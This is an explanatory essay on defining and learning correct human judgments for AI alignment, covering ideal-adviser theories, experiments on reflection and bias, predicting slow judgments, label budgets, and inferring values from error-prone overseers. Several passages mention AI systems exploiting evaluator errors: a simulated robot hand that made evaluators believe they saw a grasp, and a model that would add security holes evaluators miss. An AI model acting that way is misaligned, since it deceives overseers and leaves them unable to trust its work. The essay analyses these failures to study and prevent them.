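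Other accounts try to define what is good for a particular person. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts and traces them from Henry Sidgwick to Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. In Railton's version (1986), a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and reasoning well. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

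Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of the appeal of such theories. If a person's good depends on their own motivations, it is easy to see why they would care about it. Another attraction, which Rosati describes, is that an ideal adviser could compare ways of life that seem impossible to compare. But the actual person may be unable to use this standard when choosing. Krueger's trusted process has the same drawback, since it can define the right decision without helping anyone find it.

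If each person has their own ideal adviser, those advisers could still give different answers. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would all come to want the same things to happen in any given situation. If he is right, it matters much less whose deliberation an AI system learns from.

Brandt had found some evidence against this kind of convergence when he studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why he minded this and they did not, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but he could not find one. This is an example of a moral disagreement that more facts might not remove, though it does not refute Smith, since neither Brandt nor the Hopi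 had deliberated under ideal conditions.

Other critics doubt that full information gives even one person a single answer. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how they are presented. A table of flood deaths and a film of the flood may report the same event, and "fully informed" does not specify which one the person should see. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who does not know what other lives are possible. An adviser who knows all the alternatives cannot experience that life as the Amish person does.

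Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general objection that full information removes limits that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, someone who had experienced every friendship in history might see little value in their own. Rosati doubts that one person could take in so many different points of view, or that the resulting adviser would have any authority over the original person.

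### Choosing how to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a view of this kind as roughly his best guess about ethics, but he also thinks it has serious problems. On this view, something is valuable for a person because the person would value it after some process of idealisation. This makes it hard to say which process is the right one. If the deliberation is what makes its own result correct, people have no independent standard to check it against, as they do when they check someone's estimate of the time against a clock.

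Carlsmith imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written in a particular place in its program. An engineer could make the robot cleverer without changing the goal, and could read the goal directly instead of asking what an idealised robot would want. Human values, by contrast, are mixed up with beliefs and habits of thought, so there is no separate place to read them, and a process that improves people's thinking may also change what they value.

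Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It cannot explain the appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, except to say that the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the same process, but not whether the process would give him an insight or replace his values with something alien.

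A more ordinary example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would change them too could reasonably regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it they would regard it as a discovery. Irving and Askell's definition gives the person all the knowledge in the world, which presumably includes the contents of this novel. The order of reading may also matter, since someone who read a good reply to the novel first might have remained an altruist.

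One solution is to let people choose the process of reflection they currently prefer. But people may be as undecided about this as about the original question, and some might choose a process that locks in a false belief. Another solution is to use the process that the idealised person would choose, but this is circular because the process defines that person. It would also allow any brainwashing that leaves its victims glad of it.

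Carlsmith also considers adding more checks, such as having ten copies of himself think for a thousand years while another ten check every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The figure of 500 years in the objection to Armstrong's proposal is just as arbitrary.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these problems for many years, thinks that solving them will take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. People would need to find the right way to deliberate about values and make a case for it that convinces everyone. Dai also suspects that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and don't say so because admitting it would lower their status. If so, a large group might agree after long deliberation because disagreement had become embarrassing.

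### Experiments on reflection and expertise

Nobody can run an experiment on unlimited deliberation, but psychologists can test whether more thought or training reduces known biases. On moral questions, they need a way to detect a bias without knowing the correct answer. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers around 5,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American. The names affected how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

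The wording of a question should not change a moral judgment either. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When Tversky and Kahneman described the options by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain one. When they described the same options by how many would die, only 22% did.

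Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave a version of this problem to professional philosophers, along with variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The wording and order of the cases affected the philosophers at least as much as they affected other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among people who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion.

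The effect of a short wait is weak evidence of what a century of thought would do. The finding about experts is harder to dismiss, because some of them had presumably thought about trolley cases for years. Outside philosophy, the evidence on expertise is mixed. Irving and Askell mention research in which expertise in a field reduced bias. They also note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, and that expertise often fails to carry over to other fields.

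Reflection can change people's moral views. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article and took part in a 50-minute discussion, and some also watched a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charitable giving group. In the meat group, the share of campus restaurant purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%.

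It is not clear whether these students moved closer to the correct judgment. They saw arguments against eating meat, and a different article might have moved them the other way. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not in itself a sign of bias, so there is no test here like the names on the résumés. Some biases may also not be worth removing. One researcher in the exchange about committees suggested that snap judgments may be an important part of being human.

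### Moral facts, local norms and open questions

A moral realist thinks moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and so can avoid choosing an idealisation. Deliberation is then a way of finding the answer, and even an ideal deliberator could in principle get it wrong. Irving and Askell take no position on whether such answers exist, but say they are not yet available as a training target. A developer who believes they exist still has to decide whose judgments to use as labels.

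Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that people reason about values in the way that has worked in subjects where they can check the answers, such as physics and mathematics. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, perhaps simplicity should count in favour of a moral theory too. This makes some sense for a realist, who thinks that ethics, like physics, has independent truths to find. It is harder to justify for someone who thinks that deliberation creates the correct answer. Even the realist has to assume that a pattern found in cases people can check will continue in cases they cannot.

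A different approach gives up on a single answer for everyone. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions, and treats lasting moral disagreement as normal. It compares society to a patchwork quilt and argues that AI systems should act in ways that the people in each setting consider appropriate. It denies that this is a troubling kind of relativism, because researchers can still study which ways of learning, adapting and resolving conflict hold a diverse society together, even though norms differ between communities.

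This makes labels much easier to get, because people can report the norms of their own community today. It works well for the trust game, but less well when a community's norms are stable and cruel. A caste system can keep the peace for centuries, and a person who condemns it may violate the local norms. The researchers could reply that they want societies that adapt and flourish, and that critics help them adapt. But to say which changes count as flourishing, they need a standard beyond local custom. It is also unclear which community's norms should determine how many people will exist in the future.

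Carlsmith allows that correctness may be partly indeterminate, as baldness is. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that any of the plausible ones would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. If he is right, devoting his resources to either would be a mistake for him, even if he has no single set of idealised values.

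Let $D$ be the set of reasonable ways to deliberate about a yes-or-no question. "Yes" is correct if every deliberation in $D$ ends in "yes", and incorrect if every one ends in "no". Otherwise the question has no determinate answer. Suppose $D$ has 100 members. All 100 end in the conclusion that torturing cats is wrong, and 60 end in the conclusion that a smaller, happier population is better than a larger one. An AI adviser trained towards this definition would condemn the torture and treat the population question as having no determinate answer. One trained towards the majority verdict would say that the smaller population is better.

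Somebody still has to decide which deliberations are reasonable. If $D$ includes even one bizarre process that ends in approval of torturing cats, whether torturing cats is wrong becomes an open question too. Requiring agreement from only 95 of the 100 deliberations would prevent this and make the exact membership of $D$ matter less. The choice of 95 would be somewhat arbitrary, like any exact definition of baldness.

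Someone might argue that people should defer to idealised deliberation anyway. If the reasonable deliberations reach the same answer, people gain by following it, and if they don't, no answer was better than the others, so nothing is lost. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument replied that this reasoning works only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with a firm moral conviction could lose something they consider worth fighting for and gain only one procedure's partly arbitrary result.

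Irving and Askell think an AI system can be aligned without answering every question, but it needs to recognise what it does not know and choose actions that work out reasonably well whatever the answer is. If a decision depends on a disagreement between people, the system can hand the question back to them for more deliberation. This is not always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right at once. But Irving and Askell believe that, for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually safe, since it leaves people roughly where they would be without a powerful AI system.

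Doing nothing is less safe for the coastal city, because the sea may rise while people deliberate. The fallback also requires the AI system to identify which questions are open. Disagreement among careful people is some evidence that a question is open, but when they all agree, as physicists once did about the aether, the system would have to predict whether they would still agree after thinking for much longer.

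## An experiment in predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Researchers can test such predictions when the extra thought takes only a few minutes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, did this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They asked people for an answer within seconds, gave them several more minutes, and trained models to predict the final answer. They call a judgment fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less, and slow if it takes extended reasoning, research or discussion.

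Slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. A student looking for a good video lecture would like to know what someone thought of it after tracing all its sources. At five hours per lecture, a million such judgments would take about 2,500 years of full-time work. Clicks and likes take almost no time, and they often agree with the slow judgment, because a lecture with no sound is useless however long anyone thinks about it. A model that learned when the two agree could rely on fast judgments in those cases. The slow judgments could then go to lectures that make a good first impression but turn out to be full of errors.

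In this study, the correct judgment is the one a particular person would reach after long thought, whether or not it is true. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a 2017 talk about the pilot version, Evans sets the target at around five days of deliberation and research, a form of idealised deliberation short enough for someone to pay for. In the talk's example, Alice judges Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of government as governor of Massachusetts. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine minutes and 0% after days of work. Evans used Alice's verdict as the target rather than the truth because the project was ultimately about judgments that depend on preferences.

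### Two tasks with three deadlines

In each task, participants gave the probability that a statement was true. The first task used statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", which called for Fermi estimates (rough calculations), and participants judged them without looking anything up. The second task used claims by American politicians and journalists, and participants could search the web. The team treated professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth about these claims.

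People had 15 seconds to give a first answer to a Fermi question, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slowest judgments therefore came after at most four and a quarter minutes on Fermi questions and eight minutes on political claims, and people could finish sooner.

The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political data 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. About a third of the Fermi judgments are slow. Most participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. The team had found it hard to pay online workers in a way that discouraged them both from looking up the Fermi answers and from entering 50% every time.

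Write $h(q, u, t)$ for the probability that person $u$ gives to question $q$ at time $t$, where $t$ is 0, 1 or 2 for the fast, medium and slow answers. A model makes a prediction $\hat h(q, u, 2)$ for each pair of question and person in a test set $T$, and its score is the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(q,u) \in T} \big[h(q,u,2) - \hat h(q,u,2)\big]^2$$

If Alice's slow answer is 90% and the model predicts 70%, the error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

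To imitate a project with few slow labels, the team hid many of them during training. The lighter version kept the slow answer for 10% of the pairs, and the heavier version kept it for 3%. The team also hid the test person's own medium answer to the test question, and usually the fast one too. A model therefore often had to predict that person's slow answer mainly from other people's answers to the same question.

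### What the models could predict

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 3% kept | Politics, all slow labels | Politics, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
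| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow labels, the best method on Fermi questions was a regression that pools everyone's answers to a question. Its mean squared error was 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. These correspond to typical misses of about 31 and 37 percentage points, so even the best predictions were rough. When the team hid nearly all the slow labels, the regression's error rose to 0.114. Matrix factorisation, which film recommendation services use to find people with similar tastes, did very slightly better at 0.112. Most of the slow labels could therefore be removed with little loss, though they had not improved the predictions much in the first place. On political claims, no method did much better than guessing 50%.

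The "clairvoyant" model is given the true answer to each question and predicts that everyone will give it with full confidence. It did far worse than guessing 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. If Alice gives a true statement a 60% chance, the clairvoyant model predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.16, while a guess of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. The "clairvoyant mean" model is also given the truth, but it predicts the typical answer people give to true or to false statements. It scored 0.111 on Fermi questions and 0.112 on politics.

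Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out the true answers could improve the predictions. That is plausible for the political claims, but on the Fermi questions the regression with all its slow labels beat the clairvoyant mean without access to any of the true answers. Data on how people respond to a particular question, including their mistakes, can therefore predict their judgment better than the true answer does.

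### Why the researchers gave up on the dataset

The team thought its data were unlikely to be a good test of the problem, partly because fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped, so there was little change for a model to predict. The team recommended tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, since people will not keep working if they expect to gain nothing.

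Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the data were consistent with the best two-thirds being equally skilled. A model cannot learn that Alice is good at science questions and Bob at sport if the data barely show that Alice and Bob differ. It would help to collect more answers from each person, and answers that contain more information than a single probability.

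Finally, the models could not make use of the text of the questions. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of 2018 to learn which ones people find difficult. The regression that did best on Fermi questions ignores the text, so it can predict Alice's slow answer only if other people have already judged the question.

The pilot had already raised doubts about the assumption that more time brings people closer to a good answer. Between the shortest and longest deadlines, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on Fermi questions and from 56% to 65% on political claims. But people also became more confident, so much so on political claims that their squared error got worse. For example, someone who always answers 10% or 90% and picks the right side 65% of the time has a squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

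### Two curves that agree for eight minutes

Even a better dataset would not have fixed a larger problem with the test set. The team drew its test cases at random from the same pool as the training cases, so the same people and questions could appear in both. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page about the project, describes a more ambitious goal. Ought saw the project as practice for distillation and wanted systems that stay well calibrated on unfamiliar cases, so that they ask a person or do something safe when needed. A random test set cannot show whether a system would stay calibrated on such cases.

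The target judgments also took minutes, not the five days in Evans's definition. Suppose that someone gives a political claim a 50% chance of being true after 30 seconds, 62% after 2 minutes and 73% after 8 minutes. These are the study's three deadlines, and each is four times the one before. Let $s = \log_4(t/30)$, with $t$ now the thinking time in seconds, so that the three answers fall at $s = 0$, 1 and 2. With the same function $\sigma$ that turns reward scores into probabilities, here are two ways the person's view might develop:

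$$p_A = \sigma(0.5s), \qquad p_B = \sigma\big(0.5s - 0.1\,s(s-1)(s-2)\big)$$

The extra term in $p_B$ is zero at all three deadlines.

| Thinking time | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 8 minutes | 73% | 73% |
| 32 minutes | 82% | 71% |
| About 2 hours | 88% | 40% |
| About 8½ hours | 92% | 3% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

Curve A could describe a person who keeps finding support for the claim, and curve B a person who discovers during the second hour that the main source is wrong. A model built on either curve would have scored perfectly in the 2018 study. Recording more answers within the eight minutes would hardly help distinguish the curves, since they never differ by more than one percentage point between the first deadline and the last. An answer after two hours would distinguish them, but multiplying the extra term by $(s - 4)$ gives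 another curve that also matches A at two hours and differs from it later.

The limit therefore depends on an assumption about how judgments change with thought. Evans and colleagues expected people to move towards 0% or 100% as they got more time, and their regression assumes that judgments change in a straight line. Neither assumption is absurd, but data covering eight minutes cannot establish what people would judge after five days.

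In the pilot, 12% of answers on political claims switched sides in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. This decline could reflect people settling on an answer, but most used much less than the time available, so some of it may only mean that they had stopped thinking.

Extra time can also push judgments in one direction without making them more correct. Psychologists have asked people whether someone broke a rule in cases where the rule's wording and purpose conflict. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), making people wait before they answer leads them to follow the wording more closely, possibly because they have time to suppress an immediate moral reaction. A model could learn this tendency and predict that a person with unlimited time would be extremely literal. It is hard to say whether that prediction would be true, or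 whether the literal verdict would be better.

### Newer attempts to predict considered judgments

Language models can now read a question and apply a great deal of knowledge to it, which removes much of the 2018 team's third difficulty, but the labels have not become much slower. *JudgmentBench* (2026) recruited legal experts to evaluate answers to legal questions, but asked them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. Some evaluations involved documents of over 100 pages, which the experts could skim. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) follows up the 2018 study's idea of recording how people reach a judgment as well as the judgment itself. Its 21 evaluators took about a minute to judge each item and about five more to explain their reasoning aloud.

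Other researchers use slow judgments that institutions have already made, so they don't have to collect new ones. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to read a short description of a research idea and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, and leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, not far above the 25% expected from chance. The trained models were also more confident when they were right, the sort of calibration Ought had hoped for.

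The editors had a harder task here than in their usual work, because the descriptions left out each study's methods and results. Gong and colleagues also treat journal tier as a stand-in for quality, so their models would learn any mistaken preference that a field's journals share. Giving a general-purpose model more time to reason did not help it predict the tiers.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) used citations as labels and tested its model on papers from later years and papers from fields not in the training data. This is a harder test than a random sample, and the model passed. Researchers could run the test because they eventually had citation counts for those papers too.

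Predicting one person's considered judgment is more difficult. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. For each researcher, their system started from a model of what researchers in general prefer, adjusted it using 15 of that person's choices, and then predicted 10 more. It scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and choices the researcher felt sure about count for more.

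The starting model, which serves as the prior, mattered more than the 15 choices. Without any adjustment, it scored 0.680. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with other models and kept the same 15 choices, the final score fell to between 0.583 and 0.667. There were only 70 test choices, so the gain from personal feedback is about one extra correct prediction and could easily be luck. The effect of the prior is larger, though still uncertain in a sample this small.

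None of these systems had to predict how a view changes during deliberation. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this kind of prediction with a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a group of citizens, give them information and time for discussion, and survey them again. In this poll, held in 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and reading, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

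Jang and colleagues had six language models each play 498 people, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents to the first survey. After the simulated citizens read summaries of the arguments and discussed them in groups of six, a majority opposed resuming in all six models, with support between 31% and 49%. The results were roughly the same for simulated citizens who never saw each other's arguments. All six models could state the real panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, but they could not reproduce the process behind it. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had experts and moderators, and this may explain part of the failure.

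The Korean panel's overall view hardly moved in three days, but *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon in deliberative polls, so no single curve will fit them all. Judgments can also change without deliberation. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that researchers' ratings of the same idea drifted between occasions. A model that perfectly predicts someone's considered judgment on one day may therefore be wrong about it a few days later.

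### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on slow labels. In Evans's pilot, models did better when some of the paid time went to slower judgments instead of nearly all of it going to the quickest ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the choice more systematically. They set imaginary prices of $1 for a reliable label and 10 cents for an unreliable one, and used a small language model to produce the unreliable labels. They trained a larger model on the unreliable labels first and then on the reliable ones, using yes-or-no versions of standard reading and common-sense questions.

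| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

When the labelling budget is small, a model learns more from hundreds of noisy labels than from a handful of reliable ones. Noisy labels stop being worth buying once the budget is large. Mallen and Belrose think the larger model had already learned most of the answers in its earlier training, and that the labels mainly got it to output them. They say it is unclear how far the result applies to questions that human experts find difficult.

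More data can also fail to help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a reward model's training data. This barely improved the model, whereas adding carefully selected pairs kept improving it.

Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, worked out when cheap labels are worth their price in a simple linear model. A careful label scores an answer on $K$ separate criteria, such as accuracy, safety and style, while a cheap one gives only a weighted average of them. Let $c_F$ and $c_C$ be the costs of a careful and a cheap label, $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ their noise, and $w$ the weights in the average. If the developer knows the weights, cheap labels are worth buying only when

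$$\lambda = \frac{c_F\,\sigma_F^2\,\lVert w \rVert^2}{c_C\,\sigma_C^2} > K$$

With five equally weighted criteria, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 1/5$. If both sorts of label are equally noisy, a cheap one must cost less than 1/25 as much as a careful one. The condition is stricter if the developer also has to learn the weights. Even if the cheap labels were free, they could reduce the prediction error by less than $1/K$, or 20% here, because an average doesn't show how the individual criteria differ. For example, an accurate but dull answer can have the same overall score as a lively but false one.

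Fast judgments may have a similar blind spot. If it takes five hours of checking to find the errors in a lecture, a million first impressions will not reveal them.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, reached a related result for a developer who can buy true labels, cheap comparisons between two AI systems' guesses, or both. The best mix may leave out comparisons, but it has to include true labels, because without them the estimate does not converge on the right value however many comparisons the developer buys. Suppose that two AI systems rate the politeness of an email at 7 and 8 out of 10. A person would say that 7 is closer whether the true rating is 7 or 2. The developer can pay for a careful rating of the email to find out which it is, but cannot buy one for the sixty-year flood plan.

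## Inferring correct judgments from an explicit model of the overseer's errors

A developer who cannot get a careful judgment may still learn something from a hasty one. If a kitchen scale always reads 20 grams too high, its owner can subtract 20 grams from each reading. Similarly, a developer who knew how an overseer goes wrong could correct the overseer's labels. For example, a developer who knew that the evaluators of the simulated robot hand had mistakenly thought they saw a grasp could count their approval in favour of grasping, which is what the evaluators wanted.

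On this approach, the correct judgment is the one the overseer's values would support if the overseer made no mistakes. Each label depends on both the values and the mistakes, so the developer needs a model of the mistakes to infer the values from the labels.

### Five explanations of one reviewer

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function measures how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases. If $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation, then any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ explains the person's behaviour perfectly.

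Suppose a reviewer checks two proofs, one short and one long, and both contain an error. The reviewer rejects the short proof and approves the long one. Each number in the table is the value the reviewer puts on approving a proof minus the value they put on rejecting it.

| Explanation | Short proof | Long proof | How the reviewer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants correct proofs, but misses errors in long ones | −1 | −1 | Picks the better option for the short proof and the worse one for the long proof |
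| Fully rational | −1 | +1 | Always picks the better option |
| Fully anti-rational | +1 | −1 | Always picks the worse option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Rejects the short proof and approves the long one, whatever the values are |
| First explanation with both parts reversed | +1 | +1 | Picks the worse option for the short proof and the better one for the long proof |

All five explanations predict the same two decisions, but an AI system that acts on the reviewer's values would reject both proofs under the first explanation and approve both under the last.

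Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. Watching the person for longer would not help, since the result holds even if the AI system knows what the person would do in every situation. The system also cannot limit the risk by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is a reward function on which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

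### Simple explanations and shared assumptions

Preferring simple explanations, the usual response to such results, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the person must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations are barely longer than that program. The indifferent one, for example, only adds a reward of zero to it. Reversing the planner and the reward function in any explanation adds only two minus signs, so the intended values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. Penalising long computing times doesn't solve the problem either.

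The intended explanation is probably longer than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to specify how much of each price was due to the irrelevant number. If such details make the intended explanation 20 bits longer than a rival, a prior of $2^{-L}$ gives it about a millionth of the rival's weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended explanation is longer, but they do not prove it and call it a conjecture.

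A critic replied that the same reasoning would make physics impossible. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet looking for simple laws seems to work. The critic also suggested that the intended explanation might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. The rational and indifferent explanations would then have to contain it, so they would be slightly longer.

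The second point exposes a real gap, since only the conjecture rules out the possibility it raises. The comparison with physics is weaker. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could separate them, but this is harmless because either theory can be used to make the predictions. Two explanations of the reviewer can also agree on every decision, but it matters which one is right because the AI system will act on the values it infers. Even if the critic is right, the reversed explanation remains a rival. If its two minus signs add five bits to its description, the opposite of the reviewer's values keeps about 3% of the weight however much behaviour the system observes.

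Another commenter wanted to include what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching TV". Armstrong answered that such a statement is also behaviour, and that someone has to assume it is sincere and accurate.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will determine the rest. Armstrong later explained why the set may have to be large. About two bits of information would exclude the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations, but slightly altered versions would take their place. A developer who excluded all of those too would more or less have written the intended explanation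 by hand.

Observing the person's brain may also help. In another of the paper's examples, Alice, a poker player, holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks her cards will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter her opponent by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has an even better hand. She calls in both cases, but her brain estimates her chances from the cards in the first and from his behaviour in the second. Someone who could observe that process could tell which explanation was right, provided they knew what each part of it represented.

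### When the error model is slightly wrong

Any error model that developers write will be partly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much this matters. They first proved that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, the assumed model can be arbitrarily close to a possible person and the values inferred for that person can still be badly wrong. But the person in the proof is contrived, because their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

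Hong and colleagues then ruled out such cases with an assumption about smoothness. Roughly, raising the value of an option must never make a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true values and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then on average

$$\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

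$D$ is the gap between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the values move away from the best ones. If $c$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.01, the squared error in the values is at most 0.04, and halving $D$ halves that limit. In small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the values. This held for both simulated biases and a bias taken from real players.

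This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to improve models of human error, but it doesn't address the problem in the reviewer example. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the true values if the developer had the right error model. They also measure $D$ at the true values, so a developer who doesn't know those values can't calculate how wrong the model is. Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred values exceeds a given threshold, and found that a very mild departure can cause a very large error.

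### An evaluator who misses a security hole

Lang and Forré concentrate on one kind of error, which is false belief about what the AI system did. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole. For behaviour $x$, let $\lambda_i(x)$ be the true strength of feature $i$, $\epsilon_i(x)$ the strength that the evaluator believes it has, and $r_i$ how much the evaluator values it. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's score are then

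$$G(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\, r_i, \qquad F(x) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(x)\, r_i$$

At first, Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows everything here except the values $r_i$ and the totals $G(x)$ that depend on them. In a simplified version of one of their examples, there are two features, and the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Score | True value |
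|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code | Working code | 2 | 2 |
| B | Working code and a hole | Working code | 2 | −3 |
| C | Working code and a hole | Working code and a hole | −3 | −3 |

If the evaluator scores only A and B, the developer learns that working code is worth 2 but learns nothing about the value of holes, because the evaluator never believes one is present. A value of +5 for a hole fits the scores as well as −5 does, and an AI system trained on +5 would add holes on purpose.

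The score for C fixes this. Working code and a hole together are worth −3, so the hole must be worth −5. The developer can now correct the score for B from 2 to −3, even though the evaluator noticed nothing wrong with it. An ordinary reward model that reads the full programs would treat B and C as the same sort of program with contradictory scores. If it minimised squared error, it would average the two scores and value the hole at −2.5.

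In general, the feedback determines the true value of every behaviour the AI system might produce if adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce each behaviour's true features. Here, the belief about C matches the true features of B. When this condition fails, some ambiguity may remain, which consists of every change to the values that would alter the worth of some behaviour without altering any score.

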